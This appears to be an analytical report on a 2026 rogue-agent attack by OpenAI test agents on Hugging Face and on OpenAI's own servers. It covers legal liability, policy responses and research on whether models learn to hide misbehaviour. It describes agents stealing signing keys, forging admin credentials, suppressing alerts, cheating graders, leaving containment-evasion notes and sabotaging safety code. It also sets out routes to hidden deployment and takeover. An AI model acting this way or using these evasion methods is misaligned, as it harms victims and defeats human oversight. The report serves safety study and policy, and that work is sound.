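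The forum researcher therefore seems right about responsibility but less so about powers. Several agencies could act against a rogue agent, but no government appears to have made one of them responsible for finding and removing every copy. This didn't matter much in July, because Hugging Face and OpenAI each controlled the computers they needed to secure. It would matter much more if an agent were spread across hundreds of strangers' machines and nobody knew who had developed it. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act might help in the United States, but it couldn't authorise a shutdown in every country where copies were running.

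### Who is legally responsible for the July attack?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, makes it a crime to get into a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant acted knowingly or, for some offences, intentionally. Since they can't charge an agent, they would have to prove this about a person or a company.

Alston & Bird consider three situations. If a user tells an agent to break into a computer, the agent is the user's tool. If the user gives vague instructions to an agent with known hacking skills, the case may depend on whether the break-in was foreseeable. If the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator could reasonably have anticipated, criminal intent is very hard to prove.

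The July attack seems to fall between the last two. OpenAI told its agents to hack, but only within the test. Alston & Bird noted in their July 30 analysis that ignored warnings or disabled safeguards could change it. OpenAI's August report showed that the company had turned off some safeguards and let the test continue after the June alert. These facts make it harder to argue that nobody could have expected the attack.

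Prosecutors might still struggle to prove a crime. They could argue that OpenAI was wilfully blind, but under a 2011 Supreme Court decision they would have to show that it believed there was a high probability of wrongdoing and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Carelessness isn't enough, and OpenAI's knowledge was spread among different teams. Alston & Bird knew of no case that had dealt with criminal liability under the CFAA for hacking by an autonomous agent.

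Civil cases seem more promising. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped in Amazon customers' accounts with their permission but against Amazon's wishes. A court found Amazon likely to win some of its claims, mainly because the agent had kept going after Amazon told Perplexity to stop. It didn't seem to matter that no person had directed each visit. The court's order against Perplexity was on hold during an appeal when Alston & Bird wrote about it. A California law also generally prevents companies from escaping civil liability just because an AI system acted autonomously.

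State officials have mostly used laws that protect consumers and the public to respond to the July attack. On August 24, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena for all potentially relevant OpenAI documents to find out whether the company had broken the state's law against deceptive trade practices. Earlier that month, Alabama and other states had written to OpenAI, demanding that it stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show that it could run them safely (Priest, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI could have refused that demand without breaking a court order.

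California went further and sued OpenAI on November 16. The state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers or interferes with the public. It argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It wants a judge to order changes, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

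One part of the complaint fits poorly with the published timelines. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company learned this from its own alert of July 19. When OpenAI learned this will be central to any argument that it should have acted sooner.

A lawsuit can make a developer pay or change its practices, but it is far too slow to stop a running agent. Alabama announced its subpoena 26 days after OpenAI shut down the last version of the model it had found running, and California sued 84 days after that. If California wins, a court could force OpenAI to monitor its tests more closely, and other developers might do the same to avoid being sued. That could help developers detect future agents sooner. But a court order against OpenAI would not directly affect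 an agent that had already copied itself to someone else's server.

Lawsuits could also discourage companies from publishing what they find. According to Boone, California's case cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. Other developers may conclude it is safer to say less, or not to search their old records. Laws requiring such searches would reduce this problem, since a company could no longer protect itself by not looking.

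### When a rogue agent looks like one more criminal

Police may not realise they are dealing with a rogue agent, because so many people now use AI to attack computers. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open-weight models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were of familiar kinds but faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

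An attack by a strategically weak agent could look very similar. It would be fast and persistent, might use a cheap model or a stolen account, and would probably exploit ordinary security flaws. Investigators who traced a resold account might find only the reseller, who may not know which customer was using it.

Police would also have good reason to assume that any agent they found had an owner. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where about 17,000 people were behind more than 1.5 million accounts, an average of nearly 90 each. Police who found a rogue agent might spend weeks looking for an operator who didn't exist.

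If attacks rise, police can also investigate a smaller share of them. Suppose a police unit can investigate 200 reports a month, and reports rise from 200 to 1,000. If the unit chooses cases at random, the chance that it investigates any particular report falls from 100% to 20%. An agent that broke into five organisations would still have a 67% chance of facing at least one investigation, if all five reported it. Real police units would probably start with the biggest losses instead, so an agent that only used its victims' spare computing power might never be investigated.

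Mistaking an agent for a government's hackers could be worse than overlooking it. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's agents accessed foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. A government that traced such an intrusion to the United States might easily suspect American spies.

Mistaking an agent for an ordinary criminal matters most when police decide the case is over. If they arrest someone whose stolen account the agent had been using, or run out of leads, they may stop looking while other copies of the agent are still running.

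## Would early failures lead people to act in time?

Early failures have already led people to act. OpenAI changed how it monitors its agents within weeks of the July attack on Hugging Face. By the end of September, it had also paused its most advanced training, and AI companies had signed voluntary safety commitments with President Trump. Most of these steps probably make a repeat of the attack less likely, but they do less to guard against later agents whose failures might be harder to see.

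### What a useful warning requires

For an incident to work as a warning shot, someone has to notice it, and people outside the organisation have to hear about it and understand it as evidence of a wider danger. Somebody then has to change whatever caused it.

Warning shots are hard to understand because they do only limited harm. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who argued in response to the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug that engineers will easily patch.

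The forum post *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that an incident would be convincing if the AI system showed impressive technical ability and was clearly working against its developers. Strategically weak agents are well suited to producing such incidents because they can do something alarming but aren't careful enough to hide it.

Any single incident could still easily fail to lead to a real change. If each of the four conditions had an independent 70% chance of being met, only 24% of incidents would lead to one. With five incidents, there would be a 75% chance that at least one did. That figure is too high, though, because the same companies and governments respond each time, and whatever stops them from acting on one incident will probably stop them again.

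### Did the 2026 incidents meet these conditions?

Companies eventually noticed the incidents, though often months late. The public learned about the most serious one partly through luck, because the agents attacked a company that detected them and announced the break-in. If they had attacked only OpenAI's own computers, OpenAI could have decided by itself how much to reveal.

OpenAI revealed a lot, and it published a technical report and gave outside investigators access, but some information came late or not at all. In May, its agents attacked RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby software. According to Willison (2026), the public heard about this only in September, when three outside researchers reported it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report also leaves out the prompt it gave the agents.

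OpenAI (2026) said on July 28 that no models planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. The August report added that a model from the Astra family had taken part in the separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI said this was not the version it meant to release, so the two statements are compatible. But anyone who read only the July update would have seen less cause for concern. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

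OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world. It expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. But Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued in late July that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. When reporters asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether Hugging Face had come up in his meetings in Congress that week, he answered "not really", according to thezvi.

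Even close observers misunderstood the agents' main motive for about a month. They thought the agents were after the test's answers, and Platformer acknowledged repeating this mistake. The outside investigators' report corrected it: the agents mainly wanted to learn how to fool the scorer, which was more worrying.

OpenAI has tried to address the causes as well as the security holes. It blamed four patterns: cheating to raise a score, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It is now training models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is impossible, and to distrust unauthorised instructions. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies should instead start by removing the training tasks that reward cheating. She thought it was more fragile to reward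 cheating in some tasks while punishing it in others.

Cotra also worried that some well-meant responses would make matters worse. After the attack, there was a lot of pressure to stop testing models' hacking skills, which would leave companies knowing less about what their models can do. OpenAI also encrypted the model mainly responsible and restricted researchers' access to it. This is understandable for a dangerous model, but researchers need to run it, under much better security, to find out which changes would have prevented the attack.

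### What did people expect before 2026?

AI safety researchers had argued for years about whether there would be warning shots. In one forum exchange, a researcher expected AI systems to succeed at smaller deceptions, such as persuading a chief executive to hand over all the company's money, before anything catastrophic happened. Another compared humans to a captain who suspects the crew of planning a mutiny. The captain probably won't get a warning, because sensible mutineers stay quiet until they are ready. Strategically weak agents are like mutineers who start too soon, so their existence supports the first researcher's view.

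Those who expected warnings to bring action could cite historical examples. *Warning shots*, another forum post, uses Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Americans already knew about Soviet scientific advances, but the launch made them see what those advances meant. By 1959, the budget of the US National Science Foundation had tripled.

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, expected much less. Soares had treated the COVID-19 pandemic as a practice run for AI and advised people to use it to improve how governments handle biological risks, for example by banning gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and hardly any commercial interests depended on this research, yet Soares thought campaigners had achieved approximately nothing.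 Soares expected AI to be much harder, because companies had enormous financial reasons to rush ahead and the argument for expecting a catastrophe was more abstract.

Soares considered the reply that governments might not need to do anything very large or precise about AI, but found it hard to understand. A second reply was that campaigners' advice would carry more weight in twenty years, when they held more senior positions. Soares had some sympathy for this but doubted that sensible advisers had much influence.

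Commenters objected that one failure was weak evidence about governments in general. Governments had acted strongly after the September 11 attacks, and had worked on the Y2K computer bug and asteroid tracking before any disaster. One commenter suggested that a response is more likely when the harm is sudden and could affect decision-makers personally, and when officials already have options to choose from. A British commenter had found it fairly easy to influence policy during the pandemic.

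A defender of Soares replied that controlling advanced AI is harder than anything governments have managed before, so matching their past successes wouldn't be enough.

The COVID-19 pandemic now looks like a case where people responded slowly. In May 2025, about five years after it began, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A five-year delay would be far too long for AI if its abilities keep improving at their recent pace.

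Another commenter predicted that a warning shot might lead the main AI companies to put more effort into safety, or agree to slow down, without any change in government policy. That prediction fits 2026 well. Few people seem to have expected such a response. At the time, a prediction market gave a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

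### Was the attack on Hugging Face the last clear warning?

In a personal essay published in late August 2026, the same week as the investigators' report, Cotra called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case of cheating involved a single agent that changed a test so that it would pass. In the attack, more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted any one of them. Compared with those earlier cases, the attack felt to Cotra more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

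Cotra told Patel that later warnings might be less clear. These agents could do very difficult things over several days but seemed uninterested in hiding from people. Future agents will probably pay more attention to humans, perhaps because companies will start training them on human judgements of their work. They might then take over some of a company's computers or tamper with its training data without attacking any outsider who would raise the alarm.

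Investigators might also find that the agents had altered the logs. If agents stop reasoning in English, investigators may have to ask another AI system what happened, with no way to check the answer.

Some readers took the essay to mean that a takeover could happen within six months, and pointed out that most of the ways an AI system might seize power, such as armies of robots, wouldn't exist by then. On August 30, Cotra clarified that the six months referred only to the first stage, in which agents become capable of setting up a lasting, hidden deployment inside an AI company. That deployment could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gain control as staff handed over more of their work. By the end, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems.

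This clarification answers the complaint about timing, but critics raised other objections:

- **The attack was an engineering failure.** OpenAI could have run the test on machines with no connection to the internet or to each other. This is a good criticism of OpenAI. It is less reassuring about the industry, because Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute also had agents attack outsiders during tests, after different mistakes.
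- **The behaviour was predictable.** If developers reward a model for high scores and give it impossible tasks, it will look for ways to cheat. That is probably true, but developers will keep rewarding models for high scores, so this predicts more incidents.
- **A hidden deployment would use too much computing to escape notice.** Computing is scarce and expensive, so someone should miss it. But the July agents used OpenAI's computers for unauthorised projects for days, and staff didn't notice that anything was missing.
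- **The agents were only trying hard to pass a test.** Hiding information and recruiting others were useful steps towards that. This may describe their motives better than talk of a takeover does, though it made little difference to Hugging Face.

The "halfway" estimate is the weakest part of Cotra's argument. The agents had become much more ambitious and better at working together, but they had made little progress at hiding from people, which a hidden deployment would depend on. There is also no natural scale for the distance between changing a test and taking over a company.

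The claim about the last clear warning is stronger and depends less on the chance of a takeover. The public got a clear account of the July attack because the agents hit an outside company, left readable records, and drew in investigators who could interpret them. Any of these could easily be missing next time. Several more incidents have become public since August, so warnings haven't stopped, but well-hidden incidents wouldn't be in the news.

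### What did people do afterwards?

The responses below vary a lot in how directly they followed from the incidents.

| Response | Date (2026) | Link to the incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's new monitoring and sandboxes | From July | Very close |
| METR's call for independent investigations | Late July | Very close |
| "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by AI company employees | July 28 | Loose |
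| OpenAI's pause in its most advanced training | Late September | Close |
| OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28 | Fairly close |
| White House accord | September 29 | Probable but partial |
| British proposal for an international agreement | November 30 | Loose |

Beyond monitoring, OpenAI restricted internet access, tightened control over its models' parameters and delayed some of its most advanced training runs. Even here the attack wasn't the only reason, because OpenAI says it was also preparing for the abilities of the Astra model it planned to release.

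Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger sacrifice. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had blamed excessive persistence for the July attack, so the attack probably made it less willing to release a more persistent model.

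Holding back a release wouldn't have prevented the July attack, though, because the attack mainly involved a model that OpenAI never planned to release. The previous week's pause in training was therefore more relevant to the danger. OpenAI announced the pause after disclosing more cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by getting into government websites. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

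The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is about AI systems that automate AI research, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. Its 1,171 signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing that research. The statement appeared a week after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack, but it doesn't mention the attack and wasn't a reaction to it. Anthropic had published similar concerns in June, before the attack, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

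The attack may still have persuaded more people to sign. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. But the signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. The obstacle, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), is that no company wants to slow down alone while its competitors carry on.

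Some signatories also doubted pacing itself. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought it would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he considered a planned approach better than a panicked response to a crisis.

METR made its proposal in direct response to the attack. It wants companies to keep systematic records of agents' misbehaviour and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They should also judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the root cause. A full investigation could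 take weeks or months.

The August investigation by METR and Redwood Research fell well short of this. They couldn't run the main model and didn't examine how training had produced its behaviour. METR has since been developing a broader programme of assessments, but Cotra acknowledges that METR has no formal authority, so it depends on companies agreeing to take part.

Governments moved more slowly. In a September 4 letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws called on companies to immediately establish an agreed framework for pacing development. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *AI #185*, a weekly newsletter, attributes much of the sudden political interest to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who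 publicly warned about the danger. The incidents probably made politicians more willing to listen.

The White House accord had a similar mixture of causes. It came a week after OpenAI's latest disclosures, when companies were already under pressure over the misuse of their models. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know the standards. The commitments are also voluntary, so their effect depends largely on what the auditors can see and whether they can publish it.

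The British proposal is less closely tied to the incidents. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham's main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction, but the proposed "Manchester Compact" would also cover independent checks and the disclosure of incidents, which could have revealed the RubyGems attack sooner. Britain plans to pursue the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027, so it can't help with any agent that goes rogue before then.

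Meanwhile, companies kept releasing models. Hof (2026) reports in *More agents go rogue* that in one week in September, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day and SpaceXAI released another. OpenAI paused its most advanced training that same week. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, less than ten weeks after deciding to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

Further releases don't prove that companies ignored the warning, because a company can fix a problem and then continue. But if the danger is that agents will learn to hide before monitoring improves, a pause helps only when companies use it to improve monitoring.

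Soares's prediction therefore looks partly right. No government has yet responded to the attack with a binding law that would slow the development of more capable agents. But Soares seems to have underestimated how much an incident could change the companies' behaviour, although the defender mentioned above said Soares had always had more hope for the best companies than for governments.

### What did the Morris worm change?

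The Morris worm of 1988 led to unusually quick action. When it struck, no organisation was dedicated to coordinating the response to major computer security incidents, and administrators had to warn each other as best they could. Within days, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a team at Carnegie Mellon University that became the first such organisation, the CERT Coordination Center.

The worm met all the conditions for a useful warning. It was impossible to miss, and it spread across too many institutions for any one of them to conceal it. Experts could analyze its code, and another worm could clearly do the same. The remedy was also cheap and didn't require anyone to give up a profitable product.

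The new centre improved coordination but couldn't make anyone write safer software or install updates. One of the flaws the worm exploited was a buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for. In January 2003, the Slammer worm used the same kind of flaw to infect most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes, though an update that would have stopped it had been available for six months. No centre can coordinate a response in ten minutes, so only machines that were already protected were safe.

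Like the CERT centre, METR can recommend changes to AI companies but can't require them. The UK and US governments have their own technical institutes, but Cotra says low government pay makes it hard for them to build enough expertise. Outside researchers can't study the main model behind the July attack as freely as experts studied the Morris worm.

### How can warnings mislead people?

Catching careless agents can make a company too confident about catching careful ones. Suppose its monitors catch 95% of careless agents but only 10% of careful ones, and 100 agents go rogue each year. If five of them are careful, the company catches about 91 and misses nine. If later models are better at hiding and 50 of the 100 are careful, it catches about 53 and misses 47.

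The company would be missing five times as many rogue agents, but it would see incidents fall by more than 40% and might conclude that its models had become safer. It could guard against this mistake by regularly testing its monitors with agents that try to hide, instead of counting the rogue agents it catches.

An easy shutdown can mislead people in the same way. OpenAI stopped the July agents once it decided to, but they had made no known attempt to copy themselves to outside machines. Their removal is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI could remove agents that had prepared for a shutdown.

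Frequent incidents can also come to seem normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA before the 1986 Challenger disaster. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until a seal failed and Challenger broke apart.

There are some signs of this in AI. Familiarity with hacking tests may be one reason OpenAI's responders let the test continue in June. Some commentators dismissed the July attack as exactly what they had expected. One person who worries about AI admitted they had barely reacted because it had been so easy to predict.

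So far, though, repeated incidents seem to have increased public concern. In July, Altman heard little in Congress about Hugging Face, but by late September politicians were debating a ban on superintelligence. People may lose interest later if incidents keep happening without serious harm.

Companies can reduce this danger by deciding in advance what would make them stop. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that almost nobody is preparing for such incidents, and that preparation matters most for ambiguous ones. OpenAI had already pledged to pause development if a model reached the "critical" level of risk in its safety policy. Several outside experts thought the July attack might have crossed that threshold, according to Nolan, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. If the company alone decides whether an incident crosses the threshold, it can still treat a serious one as minor.

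## Would failed attempts teach later systems to avoid capture?

A failed attempt can help later agents, as in one case OpenAI documented. On July 19, 2026, agents got into its research computers with a key that other agents had stolen six days earlier. The key gave them access but didn't help them hide, and agents' activity set off an alarm the same day. Most of the evidence that failures can teach a system to hide comes from training experiments. Defenders also learn from the same failures.

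A failure could affect later systems by four routes:

| Route | What has to happen | Best evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | A later model reads about the failure in training and changes what it knows or how it behaves | Experiments, mostly on small models |
| Training against detection | Developers penalise what they caught, and the model drops the visible signs but keeps the behaviour | Experiments at OpenAI and Anthropic |
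| Notes and tools | An agent leaves something useful, and a later agent finds it before defenders remove it | The July 19 intrusion |
| Selection | Less visible variants survive and multiply while defenders remove the others | Theory and small training experiments |

### Could reports of failures teach a model to misbehave?

Language models first learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web, and future collections will include news stories, forum posts and technical reports about the incidents of 2026. A model could learn facts from them that would help it avoid capture, for example that Tor traffic gave away an agent at the UK AI Security Institute. It could also learn to expect AI agents to misbehave, and then behave that way itself.

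In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on such expectations. They trained four small models that differed only in their training text about AI. They gave each model thousands of questions in which an AI assistant had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. For about two-thirds of the questions, they had generated thousands of training documents about AI systems in similar situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

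| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents about misbehaving AI had a small effect, and none on questions they didn't cover, so a few hundred more articles about Hugging Face probably wouldn't make models much worse. Existing writing about AI seems to matter more, since removing most of it lowered the rate by 14 to 18 percentage points.

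After safety training, however, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. This may be because developers can more easily train away behaviour that a model already recognises. But some models given such documents only late in training stayed worse even after safety training. All the models were far smaller than current commercial ones, and picking one of two answers is a poor test of what an agent would do over several days.

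Two experiments at Anthropic in 2025 gave models documents about cheating. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu and colleagues trained a model on documents claiming that Claude often cheats. The model became more likely to cheat, although the documents contained no demonstrations of cheating. Later safety training removed the most severe effects. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

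None of these experiments tested whether incident reports help a model avoid capture. A model could benefit from learning how monitors work even if its character didn't get any worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help it infer when someone is watching, and that developers may need to filter such text out of training data. Filtering could work for a model without internet access, but an agent that can search the web could find the same text when it needed it.

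Developers can also benefit from this effect. Documents about well-behaved AI helped nearly as much when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of initial training. After safety training, that model chose misaligned actions 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model that had read such documents throughout. However, average scores on tests of ability fell by two to four percentage points.

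### Could training against misbehaviour teach a model to hide it?

A developer that catches a model cheating can fix the task so that cheating no longer works, or it can penalise the model. A penalty is risky if it depends on the sign that gave the model away, because the model can hide that sign and still cheat.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on coding tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it was about to do so. When they penalised it for such thoughts, it cheated somewhat less but also learned to cheat without writing down its intention. They advised developers not to put strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

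MacDiarmid and colleagues found a related problem later that year. After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, their misbehaving model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The training hadn't covered agentic work, and in this case nobody had penalised the model's reasoning.

Newer work suggests that models respond more to whatever scores them as training goes on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, none of which had safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions tended more towards what the grader rewarded. If a monitor's verdict counts towards the reward, such a model has a reason to learn what the monitor can and can't detect.

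The model mainly responsible for the July attack had learned some of its bad behaviour because nobody penalised it. In one training task, the model had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating increased during training. Since the model could succeed without hiding its plans, training put little pressure on it to stop writing them down.

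OpenAI's response to the attack could reduce this openness. Its monitors now alert staff, who can stop a training run, and this puts little direct pressure on a model to hide. The company is also expanding its use of graders, which score how a model completes a task and discourage misaligned behaviour. Graders put much more pressure on a model to hide, because training repeatedly adjusts it to raise its score. The danger is greatest if graders score the model's written reasoning, but a model could also learn to hide its actions from a grader that sees only actions.

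A developer could check whether a model is learning to hide its cheating by keeping one good monitor out of training. If the graders used in training detected less cheating while the separate monitor detected as much as before, the model would probably be learning to hide it. The check would work best if the monitor and the graders used different evidence, because otherwise a model that learned to evade one might evade both.

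### What did the July 19 agents inherit?

The intrusion into OpenAI's computers is the clearest known case of agents benefiting from an earlier group's work. On July 13, agents broke into Artifactory, the server that supplied their software packages, and stole the key it used to sign administrator credentials. They left an encrypted copy of the key on the server, along with the means to decrypt it and code for forging credentials. Anyone who could reach that part of the server could read these files without logging in.

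On July 19, agents in a separate test found the files and forged a new administrator credential, which the server accepted. They then gained control of a cluster of machines in OpenAI's research environment and reached tokens for its store of cloud secrets. They also set up connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. They didn't need to keep a hidden program on the server because they could forge another credential at any time.

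*AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a later account in which OpenAI puts the number of agents at five. By building on other agents' work, these five ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

The agents that found the key ran on a different model from the one that drove the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes it as a relative of its Astra model with its own later training. The files could therefore help agents that had learned nothing from the earlier model's training.

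The files were useful only because they survived for six days and the key still worked. If OpenAI had noticed the theft on July 13 and replaced the key, the later agents would have found some code and a useless key. A long detection delay therefore also gives later agents time to find what an earlier one left behind. On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They later removed Artifactory from that research environment.

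The earlier agents carelessly left the key where any agent could find it, which helped later agents get in but also let investigators work out afterwards how they had done it. A more secretive agent might have hidden the key from investigators so well that other agents couldn't use it either, unless it had also arranged a way to tell them where it was.

This evidence is limited. The outside investigation by METR (2026) and Redwood Research focused mostly on July 7–13, so the account of July 19 comes from OpenAI itself. The agents also inherited a way to gain access rather than a way to avoid detection.

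In another case, Reuters reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for "future versions of itself", on how agents could get free of the company's internal constraints. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* points out that the agent may have meant itself later in the same task, after the system had shortened its memory to save space. That would be much less worrying than advice to later models. But even notes an agent wrote for itself could help other agents that had access to them, and OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to settle this.

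Notes outside the company would be harder to clean up. According to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, agents trying to cheat on a test left messages on public text-storage sites and old wikis. OpenAI can't delete files from other people's websites without the owners' help. Such messages could also end up in the training data of any company that collects text from the web.

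Deleting notes may not stop agents from repeating a trick if their model learned it in training. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board in early July, the agents made another by putting messages in folder names instead of inside files. They probably didn't need the old notes to do this, since their model had picked up the habit in training.

### Would the least visible agents survive?

Removing the agents that people notice could leave behind those that go unnoticed. For example, suppose a model in training makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks. It cheats openly in 20, cheats in a hidden way in five and works honestly in the other 75. The developer discards 90% of the open cheating and 10% of the hidden cheating, then trains the model on the remaining attempts. Cheating makes up 8% of those attempts, down from 25%, but the hidden share of the cheating rises from 20% to 69%.

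The Price equation from evolutionary biology describes this kind of change. Its simplest form is Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄, where z is the level of a trait and w is how successfully something survives or multiplies. A trait becomes more common if it tends to occur with success. In the example, hidden cheating rises from 5% to 5.5% of attempts because it survives more often than the average attempt. It would spread faster if it also earned a higher reward than honest work.

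*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. In a very simple simulation, the reward depended only on an action's quality, and not on a second trait that was correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. If no action showed the trait, training couldn't make it more or less common.

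This last result is relevant to concealment. Training can't reward a way of hiding that the model never tries, so the model must first find it by chance or learn of it elsewhere. Combining documents about monitoring with careless training could therefore be more dangerous than either would be alone.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) gives a more general mathematical framework for why traits spread during training. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Hiding from graders might also be favoured if many tasks used similar graders, though that is an extrapolation from the theory.

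The framework models training, not agents loose on the internet. For selection to work among loose agents, they would have to differ in ways that affect how visible they are, and survivors would have to pass those differences on to their copies. Copies of one model normally have the same parameters, so most of the differences would be in their instructions, notes and setup. An agent might survive just because it landed on a poorly monitored network. Its copies might benefit if they stayed there, but they would be no better at hiding elsewhere.

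Developers could also select for hidden misbehaviour when choosing which models to release. If a company tests ten models and releases the one with the fewest recorded failures, it might pick the best-behaved model or the one whose failures its tests are most likely to miss. OpenAI was probably right to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results, but a later model that passes the same tests isn't necessarily safer. OpenAI would learn more if it added tests for each new model.

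### Could later systems hide better without learning from failures?

Later systems could get better at avoiding capture simply because they are more capable. An agent that understands networks and people well enough could work out for itself that Tor traffic stands out or that staff might read its logs.

Technical skill has already improved this way. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than Claude Opus 4 in the experiments by Air and colleagues, and it came out before the attack on Hugging Face, so the model can't have learned from it. GPT-6.2 Astra's greater skill at evading some monitors could come from training pressure, greater general ability or both.

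Researchers could separate these causes by adapting Tice and colleagues' method. They could train two otherwise identical models, one with incident reports and one without, and test how often each evaded the same monitor. If the difference was small, keeping reports out of training data would achieve little, and developers would do better to focus on the monitor.

### What can defenders learn from the same failures?

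Defenders have some advantages in learning from failures. They can keep complete records, compare them with other companies' records, and reproduce an incident as often as they like, while a rogue agent usually has only what earlier agents happened to leave behind. But defenders can't learn from failures they haven't found, and a lesson helps only if someone acts on it.

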